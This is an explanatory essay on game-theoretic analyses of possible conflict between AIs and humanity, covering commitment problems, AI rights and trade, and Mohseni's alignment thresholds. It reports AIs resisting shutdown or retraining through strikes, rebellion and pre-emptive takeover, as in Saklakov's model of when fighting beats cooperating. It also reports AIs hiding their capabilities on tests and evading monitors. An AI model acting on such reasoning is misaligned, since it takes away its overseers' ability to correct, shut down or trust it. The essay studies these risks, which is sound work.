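*Will AI and humanity go to war?* (Goldstein, 2025) considers AIs that have goals in conflict with ours, can anticipate what opponents will do, and are about as powerful as humanity. Much weaker AIs would pose little threat, and much stronger ones would have no reason to bargain because they would lose almost nothing by fighting. Goldstein compares the stronger ones to people stepping on ant-hills. In a passage quoted in The Debrief's *Conflict or Coexistence?*, he says AIs might rationally fight once their control of resources outweighs the human advantage of having designed them to be shut down.

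AIs would also have to act together. Goldstein imagines that they begin with strikes at the companies that employ them. They then pool money for projects that benefit all AIs, such as research into AI capabilities, and vote online on what to do next. Later they form something close to a government, taxing each other to pay for police forces that protect them from hostile humans and other AIs.

A civil war would require less organisation. If AIs had few or no rights in the human states where they worked, they might rebel as an oppressed ethnic group might, perhaps starting in a country with a weak government. A successful revolt there could produce the first AI state.

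The first step of the peaceful route, a strike, may be the hardest. Human strikers have leverage because their employer can't return them to an earlier state. A company whose AI stopped work could load a version saved before the AI became dissatisfied, retrain it or switch to a competitor's product. An AI strike would succeed only if AIs at many companies joined in, or if the company had lost the ability to replace its system.

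### Misjudging the odds

Goldstein thinks humans and AIs would find it unusually hard to agree on who would win. Scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, don't translate into chances of military victory. Nobody has fought such a war, and biological weapons would kill people but not damage software. Even an AI's developers can't fully explain how it reaches its decisions.

Two sides that were equally unsure who would win could still agree on a split, so shared uncertainty would not cause a war by itself. Goldstein therefore adds reasons to expect the two sides to disagree about their chances. AIs may interpret the same evidence differently from humans, and many people may assume that machines will always obey and may put the human side's chance of winning close to 1.

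There is a little evidence that AI systems judge conflicts differently from humans. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which AI agents ran eight imaginary countries and soon began arms races, even from a neutral start. It also reports that language models often reacted more aggressively than humans in military simulations. These were early systems playing games in which nobody could die, so the results are weak evidence of how a later AI would behave when its own survival was at stake.

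Human overconfidence could also reduce the risk of war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that policymakers will probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that this may make preventive wars between states less likely. The same would apply to a war against AIs, because people who don't believe that AIs will overtake them have no reason to attack early. But they may refuse reasonable terms later, when the AIs are strong.

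### AIs that keep getting stronger

AI capabilities grow with data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and AI systems may increasingly speed up their own improvement. Goldstein expects this to shift power so quickly that promises become worthless. Sudden jumps are especially dangerous because they leave no time to renegotiate.

Some things humans and AIs might bargain over would themselves change the balance of power. An AI that won the right to improve itself would be stronger in the next dispute, and one that accepted an off-switch would be weaker. Goldstein compares this to the Golan Heights in 1967, which gave a military advantage to whoever held them. He sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, since even limited improvement would shift power a little. This is too pessimistic, because a small enough shift need not cause a war. In the numerical example, humans could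 accept a fall in their chance of winning from one in two to one in three.

Humans would be more likely than AIs to start such a war. If humans accepted the poor peace in the example, the AIs would get 4 − 1.2 = 2.8 instead of the 1.9 they could expect from fighting. The AIs would do better to seem harmless until they were strong, unless they expected an attack and struck first.

A human first strike might fall well short of war. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor to prevent a shift in power, killing about a dozen people, and no wider war followed. Governments that switched off some data centres might kill nobody. Whether millions died would depend on what the AIs could do in return and whether both sides limited how they fought.

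### Missing focal points

Most wars have limits, and these often depend on what the economist Thomas Schelling called focal points, conspicuous places to stop that each side expects the other to notice. A coastline is one, and the line between conventional and nuclear weapons is another. Goldstein illustrates their importance with a game in which each side chooses between a limited and a total war:

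| | Opponent fights a limited war | Opponent fights a total war |
|---|---|---|
| You fight a limited war | You get 0.4 | You get 0 |
| You fight a total war | You get 0.3 | You get 0.1 |

Both sides do best if both hold back. But holding back is worth the risk to one side only if it thinks there is at least an even chance that the other will do the same. A focal point can give both sides that confidence.

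Focal points work best when both sides have something similar to lose. An army may spare enemy cities partly to protect its own. AIs might have no cities, civilians or borders, so humans would have nothing similar to spare in return. Data centres are often in or near human cities, which would make it hard to attack AIs without killing people. Humans also couldn't deter AIs from spreading a disease by threatening to infect them in return. A lack of focal points is the most closely connected with mass death of Goldstein's three causes, because it could turn a small conflict into a war without limits.

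Fearon was sceptical of explanations like this. He thought it far-fetched that two sides who both wanted to hold back would fail to do so, since they could talk to each other. AIs trained on human writing would also know about the Geneva Conventions and the taboo on nuclear weapons. They would have valuable things in fixed places too, such as power stations and chip factories. But data centres differ from cities, which can survive a war without taking part in it. An AI might depend on its data centre both to exist and to fight, and humans would find it hard to leave that alone.

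### Goldstein's remedies

Goldstein recommends preventing misjudgements through better tests of AI capabilities, more research into how AI systems work internally, and war games. Designing AIs to analyse evidence as humans do would also help. To slow power shifts, he would cap the growth of AI capabilities and stop AI systems from improving other AI systems.

His ideas for limiting a war are stranger. Developers could keep civilian and military AIs clearly separate. Humans could publish a price list of which computers they would destroy in return for each human city destroyed, an idea he takes from the physicist Leo Szilard. They could also give AIs their own territory, such as Antarctica, so that any fighting would concentrate on its borders.

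He also wants to make AIs less able and less willing to unite. AIs with very different designs might struggle to coordinate, and AIs with a legal place in existing countries might feel loyal to them. AI property rights could encourage trade, which would give both sides more to lose from war. Since democracies have almost never fought each other, he suggests making AIs citizens of democratic states or helping them found their own.

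Caps on AI growth look the most promising of these, because they would reduce the shift in power that makes commitments worthless. They would also suit an AI that wanted peace, since a rising side can gain by limiting its own strength. Fearon made this point and noted that European states which acquired territory sometimes let their rivals take some as compensation. But a cap would have to bind every country with advanced AI, because a government that followed it alone would fear falling behind the others.

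Some of the other proposals could shift power towards AIs or create other dangers for people. An AI state in Antarctica would have clear borders, but also a secure base for building weapons. Giving AIs citizenship might prevent a civil war, but it could leave people with too few votes to protect their farmland, as in Critch and Tsimerman's story of unplanned starvation.

### Trust and pre-emption

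Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, leaves out bargaining and asks when an AI would do better by seizing control than by cooperating. The AI earns a reward of 1 in every period in which it runs. While it cooperates, humans shut it down with a probability s in each period. If it fights, it pays a cost C, loses one period's reward and is then safe for ever. It values a reward in the next period at γ times the same reward now. Cooperating and fighting are then worth

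1 / (1 − γ(1 − s)) and γ / (1 − γ) − C.

If the discount factor γ is 0.99 and the AI has a 1 per cent chance of being shut down in each period, cooperating is worth about 50 periods' reward to it. Fighting is worth 99 − C, where C is the reward lost by fighting, so the AI would fight if C were less than about 49. An AI that cared less about the future, with γ at 0.9, would fight only if C were less than about 4, even if the chance of shutdown were 10 per cent in each period.

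Saklakov then lets human authorities respond by either trusting the AI or trying to shut it down before it acts. The AI can cooperate or fight. In an equilibrium, neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. If the AI would lose nothing by fighting, the only equilibrium is conflict, because humans expect the AI to betray them and try to shut it down first. If the AI would lose by fighting, trust and cooperation form a peaceful equilibrium.

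Even then, war could still break out. Humans who wrongly believed the AI was about to fight would still attack first, and an AI that expected this might fight back. Saklakov therefore concludes that an AI has to be both safe and visibly safe. The AI would also have to trust humans. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) notes that present AI systems have no reason to believe that humans care about their welfare, and no way to respond to humans who break their word.

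The model overstates the AI's incentive to fight because it assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If a failed attempt instead led to permanent shutdown, then with γ at 0.99 and a 1 per cent shutdown risk, the AI would need a better than 51 per cent chance of success to gain from fighting, even if fighting itself carried no penalty. The result for safe AIs is also true almost by definition, because Saklakov represents an AI that shares human values as one that faces an enormous penalty for fighting.

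Under the formula, if humans cut the chance of shutdown in each period from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the largest loss the AI would accept in order to fight falls from about 49 to 8. If they promised never to shut it down, and the AI believed them, it would have no reason to fight. Humans could therefore secure peace by giving up the off-switch, but they would then be defenceless if they had misjudged the AI.

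### Would AIs act as a bloc, or have goals at all?

Goldstein and Saklakov mostly treat humans and AIs as two teams, but the real sides might be mixed. Some AIs might defend the companies or countries they worked for, and some humans might join the AIs, as the Tlaxcalans joined Cortés. Goldstein replies that one powerful AI or a large group of copies would be enough to start a war. That is true, but a rebel AI would know that humans with AI allies would have a better chance of winning.

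Humans would also have commitment problems with one another. If a country were about to gain a decisive lead in AI, its rivals might attack while they still could. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could credibly promise not to abuse such a lead. It finds this hard if rivals are convinced that the United States would both gain the lead and abuse it, but much more practical if they are unsure. Such a war could start without any AI having hostile goals, and it may be more likely than a war between humans and AIs because states already have governments, armies and long-standing quarrels.

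AIs might also have no goals beyond the tasks people give them, in which case there would be nobody to bargain with. Goldstein answers that companies want AIs that can pursue long-term plans, that developers can't yet specify an AI's goals precisely, and that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more power and resources. He and two co-authors, Cappelen and Hawthorne, have defended this view against critics. If he is wrong, the bargaining model still applies to the people who control the AIs. Everyone else would face the same problem of getting a promise from a group whose power was growing fast.

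### A peace that is no better than losing

An AI might become so strong that no war took place. Suppose it had a 99 per cent chance of winning, and each side would lose the equivalent of 1 per cent of the resources by fighting. Both sides would then do better under a peace agreement that gave the AI between 98 and 100 per cent of the resources, which would leave humans with at most 2 per cent and perhaps nothing. Mohseni notes more generally that bargaining guarantees people only what they would get if it failed, which may be much less than they had before AI existed. In that case, people could starve under a peace agreement that both sides had good reasons to accept.

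*What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do* takes the more hopeful view that powerful agents with different goals usually cooperate, avoid each other or ignore each other. But this describes agents that can all hurt one another, and being ignored is much riskier for the weaker side. Mohseni agrees that an AI could leave people alone, but only if it wanted nothing they had, including their land and energy.

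### Could humans check an AI's intentions?

Developers can copy an AI and test the copy's reactions to a thousand imaginary crises, which no government can do with a foreign leader. They can also study the AI's internal workings and retrain it. If such methods became reliable, humans could learn whether an AI would keep a promise when it no longer had to, which would remove much of the commitment problem. Fearon assumed that a state would break its word whenever it gained by doing so, but developers might be able to build an AI that valued keeping its word.

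For now, a capable AI may have good reason to cheat on the tests. In Mohseni's model, if humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, and hiding capability is easy enough, every highly capable AI hides it, including those that care about people. Tests then miss the AIs that humans most want to find, and an AI caught hiding its strength isn't necessarily hostile. Researchers have already gotten language models to deliberately underperform on capability tests. Mohseni recommends that humans not halt an AI based on its capability alone, and that they set up ways to bind AIs to future terms while they can still stop development.

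Saklakov adds that working out what a complex AI would do in every situation may require an impossible amount of computation. That is a worst-case result, and inspectors might accept good evidence instead of proof, as they do with nuclear weapons. A more practical difficulty is that companies keep replacing their AIs. Even if inspectors established that one version would keep its promises, they would have to start again with the next, which would be more powerful and might have had no part in making the agreement.

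## Legal rights for AIs as a way to keep the peace

Even if nobody can verify an AI's promises, humans could try to make peace worth more to it than war. In the *Virginia Law Review* article *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose doing this by letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms them. Corporations, which aren't human either, already have these rights. Peter Salib is a law professor at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein is the philosopher who applied Fearon's theory of war to AI. Their argument is based on human safety, so it doesn't depend on whether AIs are conscious.

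### Why both sides attack under present law

An AI system today is the property of the company that made it. The company may delete or retrain it at will, and the courts and police would support the company against anyone who interfered. Companies also have good reason to replace an AI that shares only some of their goals. In Salib and Goldstein's example, an AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40 per cent is worth much less than one with an 80 per cent overlap. The company gets the whole benefit of replacing the first AI, but everyone is at risk if that AI fights back.

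An AI that could reason strategically would expect humans to shut it down, and might try to disempower them first. Salib and Goldstein model the situation as a game in which each side either attacks the other or ignores it. Attacking means trying to disable the other side permanently, so it includes retraining an AI as well as switching it off.

| | AIs attack | AIs ignore humans |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | Humans 1,000; AIs 1,000 | Humans 5,000; AIs 0 |
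| Humans ignore AIs | Humans 0; AIs 5,000 | Humans 3,000; AIs 3,000 |

If the AIs ignore humans, humans get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring the AIs. If the AIs attack, humans get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. Humans therefore do better by attacking whatever the AIs do, and the same is true for the AIs. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked.

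The numbers are invented, and only their order matters for this result. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games might fit the situation, and chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. The model is therefore more useful for comparing remedies than for showing that war is likely.

Threatening AIs with punishment would not help, because an AI that already expects its owner to delete it has nothing left to lose.

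### Why a right not to be harmed is too weak

Suppose the law stopped owners from deleting AIs or changing their goals, but still let owners exploit their labor. In Salib and Goldstein's example, exploited AIs that obey get a payoff of 1,500, and humans get 3,500. The AIs would get only 1,000 if they fought back, and humans would get only 3,000 if they ignored the AIs, so neither side gains by changing course. The result is a grim peace that depends on continued exploitation. If humans stopped exploiting the AIs, the AIs could get 5,000 by attacking but only 3,000 by living peacefully.

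Even this peace depends on the exact numbers. Let V be what humans get by attacking AIs that don't fight back, and T the part of V that the new right transfers to the AIs. The AIs obey only if T is more than 1,000. Humans go on exploiting them only if V − T is more than 3,000; otherwise humans would leave the AIs alone and the AIs would attack. Both conditions can hold only if

V > 4,000.

If V is 5,000, any transfer between 1,000 and 2,000 keeps the peace. If V is 3,999, the original game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but no transfer is both large enough for the AIs and small enough for humans.

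AIs would also have reason to doubt that the right would last. Whatever it gives them is taken from humans, so humans would gain by cancelling it. Humans would be more tempted to do so if the AIs were getting stronger and humans wanted to attack while they still could.

### How trade could make peace worth more

Contracts are different because both sides gain. An AI might want computing power, for example, and humans might want a vaccine it could design. Without a court to enforce the deal, whichever side delivers first may get nothing in return, so neither delivers. If a court penalizes cheating, both sides deliver, and in Salib and Goldstein's example each gets a payoff of 3.

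Humans and AIs could not keep the peace simply by signing a contract not to fight, because if one side broke it and won, no court would be left to enforce it. A court can enforce a contract for a vaccine because the court would still exist after a breach.

A successful attack yields 5,000 once, but trades that yield each side 3 can continue indefinitely. After 1,667 trades, each side has made 5,001. An AI also needs property rights to keep what it earns, and the right to sue so that people can't use threats to force it into bargains.

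Peace is still not guaranteed, because a side that expects an attack does better to attack as well, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge. Suppose that peaceful trade is worth W to each side, and the other side attacks at the outset with probability q. Trading is the better choice if

(1 − q) × W > 1,000 × q + 5,000 × (1 − q).

| Trades expected | Value of peace (W) | Trading is better if q is below |
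|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 0.1% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 3,334 | 10,002 | 83% |

At 1,667 trades, peace would require almost perfect trust, but at twice that number each side could be quite suspicious of the other and still prefer to trade. Salib and Goldstein think that granting the rights would itself build trust by showing AIs that humans meant to trade.

The model also values a gain in the distant future as much as one today. Without this assumption, even endless trade may not be worth enough to keep the peace, so Salib and Goldstein are too optimistic when they say that dropping it would generally just mean more trades were needed. If each trade is worth a fraction d of the one before, endless trade is worth 3 / (1 − d) in total, which exceeds 5,000 only if the value falls by less than 0.06 per cent from one trade to the next. A side that discounted the future by 5 per cent a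 year would need about 85 trades a year. That would be easy in an economy with billions of contracts, but much harder for an AI that expected its usefulness to end soon.

Trade would not keep the peace if both sides knew when it would end. Each side would plan to attack just before the last trade. Expecting this, each would plan to attack one trade earlier, and so on back to the beginning. Salib and Goldstein note that their result depends on the game having no fixed end, so people must always have something to sell.

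Supporters of legal rights for AIs cite evidence that trade calms human conflicts. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had long traded with each other have less religious violence today. In an experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. This is encouraging, but humans might become less useful to AIs than any group of humans is likely to be to another.

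### The AIs that rights would not restrain

The proposal covers AIs of moderate power, which might win or lose a war against humanity. Salib and Goldstein leave out weaker AIs because humans can control them without giving them rights. They also leave out AIs so strong that they need nothing from people and risk nothing by fighting. They write that "we are dead either way" if those AIs come first.

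Salib and Goldstein expect the middle group to be large, because people could keep a comparative advantage even over AIs that are better at everything. Like Noah Smith, they make an exception for an AI that is short of energy, which would do better to seize the power supply and let humans "starve in the dark". They suggest that a powerful AI might build fusion reactors to end the shortage, but this would help people only if it did so before taking the energy people need to live. Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee a wage that covers food.

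Some rights would make AIs more dangerous. Salib and Goldstein would not let AIs copy or improve themselves freely, or use privacy laws to hide their abilities. They take no firm position on whether AIs should vote. This is a serious gap, because robot voters cause the loss of farmland in Critch and Tsimerman's story of unplanned starvation.

AIs could also spend their earnings on weapons or more computing power. Salib and Goldstein would make the rights conditional on AIs not using their wealth to become more able to harm people. The threat of a fine could at least deter an AI that owns property, but not one with nothing to lose. The condition would be hardest to enforce against the richest AIs, though.

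### Living on property in a world of machines

Guive Assadi argues for similar rights in *The case for AI property rights*, but does not assume that anyone will need human labour. People could become "pure rentiers", who live entirely on income from what they own. AIs might be able to take that property easily, but each AI would then have to worry that its own would be taken next. Few AIs would work or invest if they thought they might lose the proceeds.

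Assadi's example is Alaska, which has about $1 trillion of wealth that the federal government doesn't own. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would easily win a civil war. Assadi thinks they hold back mainly because nobody in America would feel that their property was safe afterwards. He also points to Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation and took grain from peasants. The economy collapsed, though civil war caused much of the damage.

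Assadi says the argument fails in three situations. First, a single AI might become so powerful that it had no other AIs to worry about. He considers this unlikely, and gives a 5 to 10 per cent chance that AI software will rapidly improve itself without extra chips. Second, AIs might coordinate so well that they no longer needed property rules. He replies that they would still have secrets and struggle to bind themselves to agreements. Third, AIs might agree that only AIs can own property. He doubts this too, because he expects many kinds of AI to work alongside people in mixed organisations. He thinks denying AIs rights would be more likely to unite them against humans, as slavery has united slaves in revolt.

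The last situation is the most worrying, because people have often made rules of that kind. Georgia gave Cherokee land to white settlers by lottery in 1832, and the United States expelled the Cherokee six years later. Assadi argues that the expulsion hurt Americans by making other Native nations less willing to trust their offers. But the lottery winners had little reason to fear losing their new farms, since everyone understood that the rule protected white owners. The line between humans and machines would be at least as easy to recognise.

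Assadi sees Tasmania as the most plausible case in which taking everything benefited the takers, and says the Tasmanians had no authorities the British could negotiate with. In fact, most of the survivors reached an understanding with Robinson, but the settlers lost nothing when the government broke it.

AIs could tax away human wealth gradually while still trusting that property rights among themselves would hold. If the tax exceeded the returns on that wealth by 3 per cent of its value each year, people would lose half of it in about 23 years. *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a podcast interview (Filan, 2026), covers partial expropriation as a separate topic. Even perfectly secure property rights would do little for the many people who own almost nothing.

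Assadi also gives an economic argument for these rights that doesn't depend on fear. If AIs owned their wages, companies could recover the cost of training them only by building AIs that wanted to pay it back, which would make alignment profitable. The incentive is real, but an AI could be loyal to its maker and indifferent to everyone else. Companies would also have a strong reason to lobby against the rights.

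In 2009, Robin Hanson suggested that humans could live on their property under laws they shared with the machines. As Mohseni summarises it, Hanson thinks a law that all parties accept matters more than shared values. People already deal safely with companies and strangers whose values they know nothing about. But those companies and strangers can't rewrite the law on their own, whereas colonial governments broke their treaties once they safely could.

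In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) presents legal freedom as an alternative to relying on control. An AI that could pursue its goals openly would have less reason to deceive people or escape. Barnett also argues that AIs that no longer need humans have less reason to harm them. If people want only food, homes and comforts, a very rich economy can supply these with a tiny part of its output, and an AI with limited goals would have little to gain by refusing.

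### When trade stops protecting people

Mohseni's model gives a limit to how long trade alone can keep people as well off as they were before AI. It uses these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | Humans' share of all resources; the AI gets 1 − x |
| s | Productivity of resources in human hands, which was 1 before AI |
| u_H | Human wellbeing, equal to 1 − e^(−sx) |
| b_H | Human wellbeing before AI, when humans had everything: 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.632 |
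| x_h | The share that makes humans as well off as before AI |
| θ | The AI's independence: the fraction of its productivity that it would keep without human help |
| κ | The AI's capability: how much of its own goal it achieves with each unit of resources |
| α | The AI's alignment: the weight it puts on human wellbeing, from 0 (none) to 1 (nothing else matters to it) |

Human wellbeing depends on s times x, which was 1 before AI. If AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands, people need only a quarter of them to be as well off as before, so x_h is 0.25.

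Now take an AI with no concern for people, so that α is 0. If it works with humans and leaves them a share x, it produces κ(1 − x). With all the resources and no human help, it produces κθ. It gains from working with humans only if 1 − x is greater than θ, and humans match their old wellbeing only if x is at least 0.25. Both sides can therefore come out ahead only if

θ < 1 − x_h = 0.75.

The calculation assumes that people and their institutions need a quarter of resources to keep working. An AI that could produce 60 per cent as much without people would gain by leaving them anything up to 40 per cent of resources. One that could produce 80 per cent as much would leave them at most 20 per cent, which is too little. The AI's capability, κ, makes no difference because it multiplies what the AI would get both with and without people.

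Below the limit, people still have to bargain for their share. Mohseni tried about 16,000 combinations of values, and trade could have left both sides better off in 62 per cent of them. It did so in only 37 per cent, because in the other cases where both could have gained, the AI's bargaining power let it keep too much. Competition between AIs for human partners would raise people's share, but never above 1 − θ.

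Competition between humans would reduce what they gain from a deal with the AI. If several identical groups could supply what the AI needs, they would undercut one another until each got no more than it would have without a deal. In one example, the 5 per cent of people who control the AI's chip supply stay as well off as before, without any alignment, until the AI's independence reaches 0.92. Mohseni assumes that everyone else has a weaker bargaining position, and they need an alignment of 0.81 to stay as well off when the AI's independence is only 0.5.

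### The alignment that a fully independent AI would need

If θ is 1, humans add nothing to what the AI produces, and it will leave them resources only if it cares about them. Leaving them a share x costs the AI κx of its own goal, to which it gives a weight of 1 − α. In return it gets the human wellbeing u_H, with a weight of α. For people to be as well off as before AI, alignment has to be at least

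α = κx_h / (κx_h + b_H).

With x_h at 0.25, this gives the minimum in the middle column. The last column shows the alignment needed if the AI also has all the bargaining power.

| Capability (κ) | Minimum alignment | Alignment needed if the AI has all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 0.999 |

Nobody could measure a real AI's alignment as 0.98. Mohseni points out that such numbers depend on the units. If one counted human wellbeing in units a tenth as large, the required alignment at a capability of 100 would drop from 0.98 to 0.80. But in any fixed units, the required alignment approaches 1 as capability grows.

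That trend depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals: as the AI becomes more capable, the value it gets from an extra unit of resources must grow without limit relative to the value people get from the same unit. An AI that wanted as many prime numbers as possible would fit this description, but one that wanted to prove a particular theorem would not. In Mohseni's cases where the AI was nearly independent and held a strong position, the typical alignment required was 0.98 with insatiable goals and 0.51 without them.

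The premise also fails if human productivity rises as fast as the AI's capability. With κ at 100 and s at 40, the minimum is 0.80, the same as with κ at 10 and s at 4. Mohseni doubts that human productivity could keep pace for long, because people will always need some land, food and energy.

Other assumptions matter too. Mohseni assumes, without deriving it, that AI becomes more independent as it becomes more capable, and that the damage humans can do to it shrinks relative to its output. If humans could still destroy a fraction γ of that output, even a fully independent and uncaring AI would have a reason to leave them enough, provided that

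x_h < γ.

In the running example, people would need to be able to destroy more than a quarter of the AI's output. If resources became a hundred times as productive in human hands, being able to destroy just over 1 per cent would be enough.

Alignment would also have to last. Suppose that aligned AIs give people a quarter of the AIs' resources and misaligned ones give nothing. If monitors catch half of the misaligned AIs and take 40 per cent of their resources, a misaligned AI loses 20 per cent on average, while an aligned one gives away 25 per cent. If AIs multiply in proportion to the resources they keep, the misaligned ones will gradually outnumber the aligned ones.

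### How the others could answer

Salib and Goldstein can accept much of this, since they already exclude AIs that don't need people. They could reply that comparative advantage will keep θ below 1 for a long time, and that peaceful trade would give humans time to make alignment reliable. But θ has to stay well below 1, because if humans add 5 per cent to what an AI produces, trade can't give them more than 5 per cent of resources, even though they have a comparative advantage in something.

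Assadi has a better reply, because most of Mohseni's results treat the AIs as a single party. If AIs fear one another, the collapse of confidence after an expropriation would hurt them even if humans had no power to do so. In Mohseni's terms, this would raise γ, and a small increase would be enough if supporting people took few resources. The reply fails if AIs can convince each other that humans will be the only victims.

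Hanson could make much the same argument about law. Mohseni objects that if humans have no leverage, someone else must enforce the law, and it then matters whether that enforcer cares about people. An indifferent enforcer might still protect human property because powerful AIs insisted on consistent rules, but people would then be relying on those AIs never to want an exception.

The obvious reply for Barnett is to reject the assumption that AIs will have insatiable goals. Mohseni agrees that an AI with limited goals would have little reason to harm people who care only about consumption. But if people also want to be able to correct the AI, it needs some alignment to accept correction, even if its goals are limited. Nobody yet knows whether advanced AIs will have limited goals, though developers could try to train them that way.

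### Worse off than before, but alive

Mohseni's standard is whether people are as well off as they were before AI, but they could fall far below that and still survive. Suppose 5 per cent of resources would keep people alive and working. Trade could then support them until the AI's independence reached 0.95, though it would have stopped maintaining their old standard of living at 0.75. With s at 4, a 5 per cent share would give people about 29 per cent of their former wellbeing.

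If the AI became fully independent and did not care about people, they would have only the resources it left alone. That might be plenty if the AI got its resources elsewhere, as Barnett hopes, or nothing if it wanted the farmland. The model doesn't include a threshold below which people starve, so it can't predict how many would die.

It also mostly treats humanity as one party, which obscures who is in most danger. An average loss of 71 per cent would make most rich people poor, but someone living on $3 a day could not survive it.
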